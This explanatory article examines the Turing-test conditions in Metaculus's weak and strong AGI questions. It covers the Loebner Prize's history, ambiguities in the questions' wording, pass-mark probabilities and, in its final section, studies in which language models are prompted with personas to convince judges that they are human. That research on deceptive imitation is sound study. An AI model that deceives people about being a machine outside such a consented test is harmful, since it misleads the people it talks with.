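# The Turing tests in Metaculus's two AGI questions

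## The Turing test and the Loebner Prize, 1950 to 2019

Metaculus is a forecasting website, launched in 2015, whose users estimate the probability or date of future events. The site combines their estimates into a community forecast. Two of its most cited questions are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can. It has no agreed definition, so two forecasters who expect the same machines in 2035 could still disagree about whether AGI will exist by then. Metaculus therefore gives its questions resolution criteria, which are written conditions that determine when and how a question resolves.

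Both AGI questions include a Turing test among those conditions. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Question 3479 (the weak question), which opened in January 2020, requires a test of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. Question 5121 (the strong question), which opened in August 2020, describes its own, longer test.

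### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a 1950 article in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He based it on a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. In the version that became standard, the interrogator questions one human and one machine on any subject and has to say which is the human.

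The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (1994) explained the reasoning behind the test in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. We judge people intelligent by their conversation, so a machine whose conversation nobody can tell from a person's should be judged intelligent too. Passing is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since a machine might think well but imitate people badly.

Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. A 30% error rate is well short of perfect imitation, which would leave interrogators guessing and wrong 50% of the time. Turing meant the figure only as a prediction about the state of computing, though later writers often treated 30% as the pass mark for the test. His article sets neither a number of judges nor a minimum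 length for a valid trial, so anyone who wanted to run the test had to invent those rules.

### The prize and its three awards

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, first turned the test into a regular public contest. The Loebner Prize home page dates the contest to 1990, when Loebner agreed to pay for it under an arrangement with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a research centre in Massachusetts. He pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose responses were indistinguishable from a human's. Each year's most human-like program would receive a bronze medal and a smaller sum, "irrespective of how good it is in an absolute sense". A program could therefore "win the Loebner Prize", as newspapers usually put it, just by being more human-like than that year's other entries.

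The International Herald Tribune (2001) described the middle prize, silver, as a medal and $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges by conversing in text. To win gold, a program also had to respond verbally and visually, so that it sounded and looked like a person. In an email headed *Re: Turing Test question*, Loebner (2001) recalled arguing unsuccessfully with the prize committee for a robotics criterion. The whole committee later resigned, and Loebner then added the audio-visual requirement himself, to loud protest from AI researchers and enthusiasts online. Nobody ever won silver or gold.

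### The first contest and its critics

The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Shieber served as a referee and wrote a detailed account. The prize committee saw no chance that any program of the day would pass Turing's own test, so it weakened the test in two ways. It limited the judges to a single topic with each program and each confederate (a human participant whom the judges must tell apart from the machines). The rules also forbade "trickery or guile" and told judges to talk as they would with another person. The organisers recruited judges and confederates through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Because of faulty equipment, only two of the four planned confederates took part, and after a delay of almost two hours the committee cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about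 seven.

Each of the ten judges ranked the eight terminals from least to most human-like, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. Five judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", which helped because nonsensical replies could pass as whimsy. Many of its replies were the judge's own sentences with the pronouns swapped, a trick from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human confederate who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

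A very simple program had therefore fooled half the judges at the first attempt, the same fraction later required for the silver medal. That fraction means little unless we know who the judges are, what they may ask and how long they have.

Shieber thought the Loebner Prize was misconceived. Its limits on topic and tone invalidated Turing's inference, which depended on the interrogator's freedom to ask about anything. The limits were also hard to apply. The referees debated, for example, whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was a question about Washington. Shieber's deeper complaint was about incentives. A technology prize works when its goal is just beyond existing techniques, as with the prize for human-powered flight that Henry Kremer offered in 1959 and a team won in 1977. Shieber asked readers to imagine a yearly flying prize in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first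 winner would have springs on his shoes, and his rivals would all build bigger springs because a year is too short to invent the airfoil.

Shieber quotes Loebner as saying in the prize's defence that people had been discussing the Turing test and "nobody was doing anything about it". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the committee, told Shieber that people would learn little about AI from the prize for a long time but might learn something about social psychology. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI, called the contest a publicity stunt and in 1995 offered a reward to anyone who could stop it. Loebner responded by declaring Minsky a co-sponsor. In the correspondence that prompted Loebner's 2001 email, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected that a real Turing test was "not a one-night affair" and that fooling some of the people some of the time proved nothing.

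The organisers met part of this criticism by letting judges discuss anything from 1995. Judges had five minutes with each participant in 2003, more than twenty minutes with each human-machine pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes with each pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes with each pair from 2010. The best-known near miss came under the five-minute limit in 2008, when a program named Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges who questioned it, or 25%, a little below the figure in Turing's forecast. From 2014 a British learned society, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), ran the contest at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked on wartime codes.

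Shieber's point about springs held up better than the point about topics. Dhondt (2017), who entered that year's contest, reports in *Turing Test 2017 results* that all four finalists relied mainly on stock responses triggered by certain keywords, along with some more advanced techniques. Dhondt's own program, Arckon, composed its answers word by word. When neither Arckon nor the finalists understood a question, the finalists often got a point for a generic reply and Arckon did not. The 2017 final was also a poor test because two of the four programs failed to respond for half of it, after late changes to the software interface.

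### The 2018 contest

The 2018 contest was the last in the traditional format. It had two stages, and only the second was a Turing test.

In the selection round, AISB asked each of eleven programs the same 20 questions in the same order, with no follow-up questions tailored to a program's answers. Each answer could earn up to two points, for a maximum of 40. Martin (2018) recorded the answers and marks in *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*. Some questions were small talk ("How are you feeling right now?"). Others required a little knowledge or arithmetic, and the last two were versions of the Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only with common sense. One described someone who had to go to the toilet during the film "because it was too long", and asked what was too long.

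Tutor, by Ron C. Lee, came first with 27 points. Mitsuku, by Steve Worswick, had 25, followed by Uberbot with 22 and Colombina with 21. The median program scored 19. Even these scores overstate the programs' ability, because a plausible evasion could earn full credit, as when Tutor got two points for being unsure who said "I have a dream". Dhondt had noticed the same leniency a year earlier, when people who took the test for comparison received full marks even for generic or erratic answers.

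The final, at Bletchley Park on 8 September, worked as follows.

1. Four judges faced four programs and four confederates over four rounds.
2. In each round a judge held two typed conversations side by side, one with a program and one with a confederate, for 25 minutes in all.
3. The judge then decided which of the two was the program.
4. The participants rotated, so that by the end every judge had met every program.

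The judges therefore had 100 minutes in total for each program, which they had to divide between it and its human rival. The psychologist Ian Hocking judged the 2014 final, which used the same arrangement, and reported in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* that no rules guided the conversations. Judges in the final could follow up a strange answer until the round ended, which the selection round did not allow.

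Under the rule as usually stated, a program that fooled half the judges, or two of the four, would win silver, but accounts from the AISB years do not quite agree. Hocking put the requirement at three of the four judges. BBC News, covering the 2015 final live, reported that fooling half the judges would win the $100,000 grand prize, probably because it confused silver with gold.

With only four judges, a program is much less likely to win silver if it must fool three of them rather than two. If it imitates a human so well that each judge can only guess, and the judges guess independently, it fools at least two with probability 11/16 (69%) and at least three with probability 5/16 (31%). A flawless program could therefore miss silver by chance under either rule. A weaker program could also win it by chance. One that fooled each judge with probability 0.3, the level in Turing's forecast, would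 fool at least two about 35% of the time and at least three about 8% of the time.

Mitsuku won the final and took the bronze medal, for the third year running. Its answers in the selection round suggest that it was far from silver. Some were good. It answered "Where should one look for love?" with "On the internet", and it correctly counted eleven letters in "abracadabra". But when asked for the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 90 and 30 degrees, it answered "Earth is the third planet." To "What do you hold when you shake hands?" it answered "I think about computer programming a lot." Its reply to the question about the film and the toilet ended in what reads like a dictionary definition of the word "long".

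These are single answers to prepared questions. A person might also get the geometry wrong, but no person would do so in the way Mitsuku did, evidently by matching the word "third" to a stored fact. A judge in the final who saw one such reply could spend the remaining minutes prompting more of them.

### The last contest

In 2019 AISB moved the contest to Swansea University and changed its format. Neowin's *A tangible Turing test* reported beforehand that members of the public would talk to the chatbots in place of a selected panel, and that there would be no human competitors. "No-one's quite sure how it will pan out," Worswick said. Visitors, including schoolchildren, knew in advance that they would be talking only to programs. They could vote for the most human-like chatbot, and a jury also picked favourites, but the event could not award silver because there were no human confederates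 for whom a program could be mistaken.

AISB (2019) announced that 17 chatbots had competed between 12 and 15 September and that Mitsuku had won for the fifth time. By then the prize had little standing in the industry. BBC News' *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* called Worswick a designer from Leeds and described the contest as relatively obscure, although it was one of the only real-world Turing tests. AISB held no contest in 2020, and that November BBC News' *Robot Bores* called the competition defunct.

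## How the two questions word their tests

### The weak question

A Metaculus user named Anthony opened the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020, four months after the last Loebner contest. An early version defined "an artificial general intelligence", and the words "weakly general" came later. Metaculus also lists the question as *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020).

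Its one-line Turing-test clause requires an AI system to "reliably" pass the kind of Turing test that would earn a program Loebner's silver award. The clause gives no test length, number of judges or pass mark, so readers have to look for those in the contest's rules.

The same system must meet three other criteria. It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that AISB included in its selection round. It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

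All four tasks are supposed to be easy for "a typical college-educated human". The system must also be "unified", meaning it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. A set of specialised programs joined together would not count, nor would a chatbot that could imitate people but do none of the other tasks.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it, whereas an exam stays the same whatever the machine's weaknesses are.

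The question can still resolve without anyone holding a Turing test. Either a direct demonstration of the system or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that it could meet the criteria would be enough. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

### The strong question

Matthew Barnett wrote the strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which opened on Metaculus on 23 August 2020. He described his own test instead of referring to an existing contest. The clause describing the test has four parts in the March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

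- The system must be able to "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test".
- The participants can send text, images and audio files, as they would in an ordinary messaging app.
- The judges have instructions to ask "interesting and difficult questions" that give the human participants an advantage, and to unmask the computer.
- A single demonstration of an AI passing such a test, or a sufficiently similar one, is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test is well designed.

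This test falls somewhere between Loebner's text-only silver award and the audio-visual gold in the media it allows. Under Barnett's clause, a judge could send a photograph and ask what is odd about it, or ask for a voice message in reply, but the listed media do not include live calls or video.

The other three criteria are also harder than those in the weak question. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent. It must average at least 90% on exam-style questions that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled from many fields. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS on the first attempt. Barnett's human standard is correspondingly looser, since the criteria need only be "completable by at least some humans".

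The prediction-market site Manifold has a copy of the strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which preserves an earlier version of the text and its resolution rules. Under those rules, the question can be resolved by a demonstration or a developers' statement, as in the weak question, or by a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. This committee could resolve the question even if nobody had demonstrated or announced a qualifying system, whereas the weak question's committee votes only if there is a dispute.

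### What the clauses leave open

The table compares the two clauses. Where the weak question has no rule of its own, the table adds the Loebner rule that a reader would probably apply.

| | Weak question (3479) | Strong question (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No figure; Loebner finals from 2010 allowed 25 minutes for each human-machine pair | Two hours |
| Media | None listed; silver was for text | Text, images and audio files |
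| Judges' instructions | None | Ask difficult questions that favour the humans, and unmask the computer |
| Judges' expertise | No requirement | No requirement |
| Pass mark | No figure; silver usually meant fooling half the judges | No figure |
| Passes needed | "Reliably", with no number | "Reliably", but one demonstration is enough |
| Who rules on disputes | The author and two AI experts, by majority | Metaculus's administrators on the design of the test; in the earlier version, the author and two AI experts could also resolve the whole question |
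| Human standard | Easy for "a typical college-educated human" | Possible for "at least some humans" |

The most serious gap in the strong question is that it sets no pass mark. Two organisers could define success differently in a two-hour adversarial test and reach opposite verdicts on the same transcripts. The weak question at least refers to a contest that had a pass mark, even if accounts of that mark differ.

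The strong question also has no rule about who the judges should be. Under its instructions, they must ask difficult questions, but a person who has never studied chatbots may not know which questions are difficult for one. Barnett's instructions would have helped the non-expert judges of the first Loebner contest, though knowing something about how the programs worked might have helped them more.

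The "2-hour" in the strong question could mean that each judge spends two hours with each participant, or that the whole test lasts two hours. If two hours is the total, the test is only slightly longer than the 2018 Loebner final, in which the four judges together had 100 minutes for each program and its human rivals.

Another forecaster filled some of these gaps when reusing most of Barnett's clause for the Manifold question *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test*. The Manifold version specifies that the judges are AI experts who understand the weaknesses of AI. It also replaces the Metaculus question's single demonstration with a warning that "several tests might be required to indicate reliability".

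### Barnett's stand-alone test question

Barnett later wrote a more precise test himself. His question 11861 (the stand-alone test question), *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, opened on Metaculus on 19 July 2022. He left out the model car, the exam questions and the programming problems, and defined each term in the title.

- A test is long if the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours.
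- It is informed if all the judges and all the confederates have an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and of how it fails.
- It is adversarial if the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the confederates do their best to show that they are human.
- The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates.

The rule for confederates matters because a human who gives lazy answers, or pretends to be a bot for fun, makes the machine look better by comparison. Under Barnett's definition, the confederates therefore work against the machine, and Metaculus's administrators will try to exclude tests in which participants cheated or broke the rules. The strong question has instructions for the judges but none for the confederates.

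The stand-alone test question is looser about media, allowing any format in which participants can communicate in natural language, so a text-only test could qualify. It is stricter about evidence, because it resolves only when someone publishes a credible document showing that an AI passed such a test. A developer's confident statement that its system could pass would not be enough.

When the new question was still recent, Barnett replied to a list of AGI definitions that included the strong question's criteria. He said that "this operationalization is out of date" and that the new question defined AGI more thoroughly and clearly. The new question replaces the four criteria with one. Barnett explained that a test of this quality should be extremely difficult for an AI that lacks extensive knowledge, common sense, skill at deception and the ability to reason at least as well as people do.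 Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market that recommends his criteria to its traders, quotes this explanation.

That reasoning works for the exam and programming criteria, since an expert judge with two hours can ask a participant to solve both kinds of problem. It does not work for the robotics criterion, because a machine could talk convincingly about building a model car without being able to pick up a part.

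Metaculus has not added the new definitions to the strong question. The clause in Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026 is identical to the one in Manifold's earlier copy. It doesn't require expert judges or include a rule about 20% of the confederates. Metaculus did edit other parts of the question between those two versions. For example, it dropped the requirement to score at least 75% in every subject of the exam-style dataset but kept the required average of 90%. The administrators could still consult Barnett's newer definitions when they decide whether a test is "well-designed", but the strong question doesn't require them to.

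### An earlier two-hour test

Barnett's proposal for a two-hour Turing test had a precedent. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The rules, set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), describe each trial in much more detail than either AGI question does.

1. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three human "foils", by text message for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the computer.
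2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
3. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The computer has to succeed at both the verdicts and the ranking. The candidates may invent life stories, and the judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. A three-person committee, with one member from each side of the bet and a third from the middle ground, chooses the judges and foils and writes the detailed procedures. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules do not set how many the computer must pass. They also do not require the judges or foils to be AI experts.

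Barnett knew of the bet before writing the strong question. Less than four months earlier, on 3 May 2020, Barnett posted *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) to invite forecasts on whether a computer would pass the bet's test by the deadline. Both tests last two hours, but that alone does not show that Barnett took the figure from Kurzweil's rules. A computer that won the bet would not automatically satisfy the strong question, because the bet's interviews are text only. For the win to count, Metaculus's administrators would have to decide that the test was "sufficiently similar".

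### Pass marks and the word "reliably"

A test can be hard because the judges are skilled and have plenty of time, or because the machine must fool a large share of them. To look at the pass mark alone, suppose a machine imitates people perfectly, so the judges can only guess. We can assume they guess independently.

Under the usual silver rule, the machine has an 11/16 chance of passing, or about 69%, when four judges each choose between it and one human, as in the 2018 final.

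Now take the rule in the stand-alone test question, with four judges and five confederates. Twenty per cent of five is one, so a judge counts in the machine's favour by rating it above any one of the humans. This happens unless the judge puts the machine last of the six participants, so the probability is 5/6. The machine fails only if fewer than two judges rate it above a human:

(1/6)⁴ + 4 × (5/6) × (1/6)³ = 21/1296, or about 1.6%.

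It therefore passes about 98% of the time. The test with expert judges and determined confederates has the easier pass mark.

The Kurzweil–Kapor rules are harder for a perfect imitator to pass than either of these. If each judge ranks the four candidates at random and calls only the lowest one a machine, the computer passes a trial with probability 9/16, or about 56%. Every failure involves the ranking requirement, because a computer that at least two judges rank last, and so call a machine, also fails on its median rank.

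Under Barnett's lower mark, half the judges have to find the machine more convincing than the least convincing confederate, rather than as convincing as the average one. At the 1991 contest, three of the ten judges took Cynthia Clay for a computer, so one human could well do poorly. Requiring confederates to be experts who are trying to prove they are human makes this less likely.

The stand-alone test question does not fix the number of confederates, and this number changes the pass mark. With one confederate, each judge faces a two-way choice, and the machine's chance of passing drops to 69%, the same as under the silver rule. With six, the machine must beat two of them, and its chance is about 93%. A perfect imitator has the best chance with five.

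Using more judges does not solve the problem with the silver rule. With 100 judges, a perfect imitator would fool at least half of them only 54% of the time, because the pass mark equals the score expected from guessing. Under Barnett's rule with five confederates, a perfect imitator's expected score is 83% and the pass mark is 50%, so adding judges makes a pass almost certain.

Both AGI questions use the word "reliably" in their Turing test clauses. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* points out that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. Under the silver rule with four judges, it would win three contests in a row only 32% of the time, and at least nine out of ten only 13% of the time. The same figures apply to a person who takes the machine's place. The weak question's criteria are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated human, so "reliably" cannot sensibly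 mean winning nearly every contest of this kind.

However, a single win is weak evidence. A program that fooled each judge with probability 0.3 would have a 35% chance of winning any one contest and about a 72% chance of winning at least one of three. Because the strong question requires only one demonstration, the administrators would need to know how many times the developers had tried, as well as what happened in the successful test.

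A more useful reading is that the machine should fool judges about as often as a human would over many conversations. Suppose 100 judges each made a two-way choice, and a machine had to fool at least 40% of them to pass. A perfect imitator would pass about 98% of the time, and the program that fooled each judge with probability 0.3 would pass only about 2% of the time. Neither AGI question has a rule like this, so whoever judges a claimed pass will have to decide how many conversations are enough and how close to a human's rate the machine's must be.

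## What a Loebner-type test means without the Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize's organisers decided how long the conversations lasted, who judged them and how many judges a program had to fool. They changed these rules several times, and nobody has set any since 2019. Forecasters of the weak question therefore have to choose which version of the contest to assume, and some versions are much easier for a machine to pass than others.

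### Format and length

The 2019 contest is no guide to what a Loebner-type test means, because it had no human confederates and could not award the silver prize. AISB had made it part of a public-outreach event for the first time. The 2023 LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* assumes that Anthony's clause refers to a more traditional contest with judges, and uses the 2018 final as its example.

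That is a sensible default because the 2018 final was the last that could have awarded silver. But the five-minute finals of 2008 and 2009 could also have awarded it, and Elbot's near miss came under that shorter limit.

A simple model shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose each minute of questioning has a 5% chance of producing a reply that gives the machine away. A judge who sees no such reply guesses. Each judge splits the time equally between the machine and the human, and the machine must fool two of the four judges.

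| Time for each human-machine pair | Minutes each judge spends on the machine | Chance of fooling one judge | Chance of silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (2008 and 2009) | 2.5 | 44% | 59% |
| 25 minutes (2010 to 2018) | 12.5 | 26% | 28% |
| 2 hours (one reading of the strong question) | 60 | 2% | 0.3% |

The 5% is only an illustration, and a skilled judge would find giveaways faster. Still, the same machine would probably win silver under the 2008 time limit and miss it under the 2018 one.

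The LessWrong post describes the 2018 final as 100 minutes of questioning by expert judges, which makes it sound harder than it was. The four judges divided that time among themselves and also had to question the confederates, so each had only about twelve minutes with the program.

The post also says it is unclear how much the judges and confederates knew about each other. A judge who knew a confederate could ask about something only that person would remember, and no machine could answer. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet's rules prevent this by requiring judges and human participants to be strangers, but Anthony's clause has no such requirement.

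### How much the judges must know

In a comment that forecasters have since described as old, Metaculus's administrators interpreted the silver clause to mean "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", as opposed to judges with little or no knowledge of the field. On this reading, a trial judged by ordinary members of the public would not count. Our World in Data's March 2023 copy of the criteria has no such rule.

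The administrators based their interpretation on transcripts of past contests, in which the chatbots had to answer Winograd schema questions. They seem to have assumed that only someone who knew where chatbots fail would ask such questions. But the questions are evidence of what the judges knew only if the judges chose them.

Martin's transcripts show that in the 2018 selection round, AISB asked all eleven programs "Do you understand Winograd Schemas?" as question 18 of a fixed list, and then gave them two examples. One was the sentence about the film and the toilet, and the other was a question about what may be eaten when a chicken roosts with a fox. Martin dated the transcripts 30 July, almost six weeks before the final.

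These questions had little effect on which programs reached the final. Only Momo got both examples right, and it finished eighth. Uberbot, which came third, correctly described a Winograd schema as a complicated question designed to confuse people and chatbots, but gave evasive answers to both examples. Johnny & Co. identified the second example as "yet another Winograd schema" and said it would pick an answer at random.

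If the administrators were relying on these transcripts, their argument fails, because the questions show only what the organisers of the selection round knew. Transcripts from a final are better evidence because they show what judges asked. The University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) record conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky in that year's final. One judge opened with "Hi, if we shake hands, whose hand are you holding?" This question requires the same kind of common sense as a Winograd schema, though it isn't one because it has no ambiguous pronoun.

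At least one judge in a final was therefore trying to expose the machine from the first message, even with only five minutes for each pair. That supports the "adversarial" half of the administrators' interpretation, but it is weaker evidence that judges were well informed, because someone who knew nothing about AI could think of the handshake question. The administrators may have chosen the more useful test to forecast, but the contest's history does not show that silver always required expert judges.

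### Who decides, and on what evidence

It is also unclear whether the administrators' interpretation is binding. The March 2023 criteria send disputes to the committee of Anthony and two AI experts and give the administrators no special role. Metaculus still listed Anthony as the author in late October 2025, when the question was open. If the voting rule still applies, the committee could accept a test that the administrators would reject.

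The committee would also have to interpret "reliably". A program needed to win only one contest to earn Loebner's silver medal, so Anthony's wording appears to set a higher standard than the prize did. The weak question is also stricter than Barnett's on this point, because it has no allowance for a single demonstration.

Developers can make a "confident credible statement" in place of a test, and this option matters more now that they have no annual contest to enter. The statement must be about an existing system, and a publicly released chatbot may be bad at pretending to be human even if it is very capable. For example, a judge could ask for instructions that its developers have trained it not to give, and identify it as a chatbot by its refusal.

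Knowing too much is another giveaway. The LessWrong post quotes Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, on a judge who asks for the population of Norway. The exact figure would be more useful, but "no idea" would be more human. The post guesses that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), or perhaps only the right instructions, could solve this fairly easily. The difference could affect the ruling, because a system that needs only instructions already has the ability, whereas if more training is needed, the developers would be talking about a system they have not yet built.

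The same problem came up on Manifold, in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* A trader asked what would happen if nobody tried the silver test and experts disagreed about whether a machine would pass it. The market's creator said they would resolve it "Yes" if they believed the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. Another trader objected that industry experts are biased and compared this to asking car salesmen about their cars. The objection applies more strongly to Metaculus's rule, which accepts a statement from the people who made the system. The rule's only safeguards are the word "credible" and the possibility of a vote.

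Some commentators already count the silver criterion as met. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (March 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had gone through the criteria on X. Citing a post by Stefan Schubert, Mollick credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with passing a Loebner-style test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the weak question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. A newer model would presumably match the older ones on the SAT and the schemas, but not necessarily at imitating a person, since developers do not usually train chatbots to do that.

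Under the March 2023 criteria, the question resolves to the day when a report first made the qualifying system and its capabilities public, even if the committee votes years later. If the committee decided in 2027 that a system announced in 2025 had qualified, the answer would be 2025. The community estimate in October 2025 was 17 October 2027, so anyone who shared it was expecting that no committee would later approve a system that already existed.

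### Is silver the hardest of the four criteria?

When the LessWrong post appeared on 7 May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024. The post described this as hard to imagine, mainly because of the silver test.

The post argues that a suitably fine-tuned version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would probably have been indistinguishable from a human on the 20 selection questions of the 2018 contest, because the judges could not follow up, but that the final was much harder. Its evidence is the author's experience of playing Human or Not, an online game in which people chat for two minutes and then guess whether they were talking to a person or a bot. The author found that even an unpractised player could usually tell, unless a human was deliberately pretending to be a bot. This was one person's experience with the bots in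 one game, but it involved live questioning, which the selection transcripts did not.

A commenter replied that the author should imagine AI taking over all AI software research and development by July 2024. Such a system would soon set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and lead to a system that could win silver.

The author answered that automating research by that date was even harder to imagine. A machine can pass for human without passing for a brilliant researcher, so automating research might well be the harder task. The timing also made it unlikely. OpenAI had said it would not start training GPT-5 for at least six months, so training could begin in December 2023 at the earliest. With about four months for the main training and six for fine-tuning and testing, GPT-5 could not come out before September 2024.

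The author's doubts about July 2024 have proved right so far, since the weak question was still open more than a year after that date. But this does not show that silver was the criterion keeping it open. The argument that only the silver test has an opponent explains why it is harder than a fixed exam on the same material, but does not show that imitating a person is harder than exploring every room of *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. On Manifold, one trader called the Turing-test criterion "beyond trivial", and another replied that no system had yet reached the required standard in the game.

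Part of this disagreement is about which silver test people have in mind. A five-minute test with judges who know little about chatbots could well be easier than the Atari game, but a 25-minute test with informed and determined judges might not be.

### What happened to related questions

Anthony's silver clause links to an older Metaculus question, number 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* In December 2024, that question was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution. Its 791 forecasters together put the probability at 60%.

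This question is the nearest thing to a precedent for the weak question's clause. A "Yes" would mean that Metaculus had accepted some test as equivalent to silver, and forecasters could see from it what length and what kind of judges were good enough. The meaning of "reliably" would still be open, since a machine can pass a test once without being able to pass regularly. A "No" would be less informative, because it could mean either that machines had failed or only that nobody had run a suitable test before the deadline.

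Metaculus question 8025, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, was about the prize itself. Its date range started on 20 October 2021, two years after the last contest. Only five people made forecasts, and their median was July 2031. By December 2024 Metaculus had resolved the question as "Ambiguous", its verdict for questions with no clear answer. The weak question need not resolve the same way, because it requires a test "of the type" that would win silver, not an actual medal.

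The weak question's Winograd criterion had a similar problem, but Anthony gave it a better fallback. The criterion links to *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, in which Anthony (2018) invited forecasts about a contest based on the pronoun puzzles. Metaculus resolved that question as "Ambiguous" too, on 31 December 2020. The weak question also names a public dataset, Winogrande, and allows any comparable set on which humans score at least 90%, so a developer can meet the criterion without a contest. The silver clause names no substitute and gives no human score for comparison.

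Another Metaculus question, *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), is about the wait from a machine passing silver until AGI. In November 2025 its 41 forecasters put the wait at 1.3 years, which is hard to reconcile with the two main questions. Their estimates in October 2025 were October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, more than five and a half years apart. Since silver is one of the conditions for the weak question, a machine should normally pass it by that question's date, so the wait from silver to general AI should be at least as long as the gap between the two estimates. The small group of forecasters may have been using a different definition of AGI or a stricter idea of silver.

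### The strong question's alternative

Barnett described the strong question's test himself, so its format does not depend on a contest still running. But Metaculus's administrators have to approve the design, as a February 2026 copy of the question confirms (Longterm Wiki, *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*).

This makes the administrators' opinion part of the strong question's criteria, whereas in the weak question it is only an interpretation that a committee might overrule. Forecasters therefore have to predict the administrators' judgement as well as AI progress. Someone could run a two-hour test with non-expert judges and a pass mark of 40%, publish a success, and learn only afterwards whether it counted. The administrators would then be judging the design of a test whose result they already knew. Developers could avoid this by asking the administrators to approve the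 judges, the confederates and the pass mark before the test starts, though the strong question does not require it.

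## Chatbots and the two tests, 2023 to 2026

The programs in the last Loebner finals relied mostly on stock replies. Large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, are much better at imitating people, and researchers began testing them on ordinary judges in 2023 and 2024. Those studies used a two-party format, in which a judge talks to one participant and says whether it is human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that judges in one of these studies took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time.

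These figures are hard to interpret, because a judge who calls everyone human will pass every machine. A three-party test, the format of the 2018 Loebner final, avoids this problem because the judge has to choose between a human and a machine and can't call both human. In this format, judges had identified earlier language models more than 90% of the time.

### The three-party study

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released their first three-party results in March 2025 and published the full study in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each person played up to eight rounds, half as the judge and half as the confederate.

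The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one for each participant, and had up to five minutes to question both. The judge then chose which participant they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge sent each participant about four.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, the 1960s program whose tricks had worked at the first Loebner contest. They included ELIZA to check that judges could recognise a weak program. In a basic prompt, they told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. The prompt also included recent news and facts that the human participants would know, such as the psychology courses on offer. In some rounds they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a persona prompt, with instructions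 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

The table gives each system's win rate, the share of conversations in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

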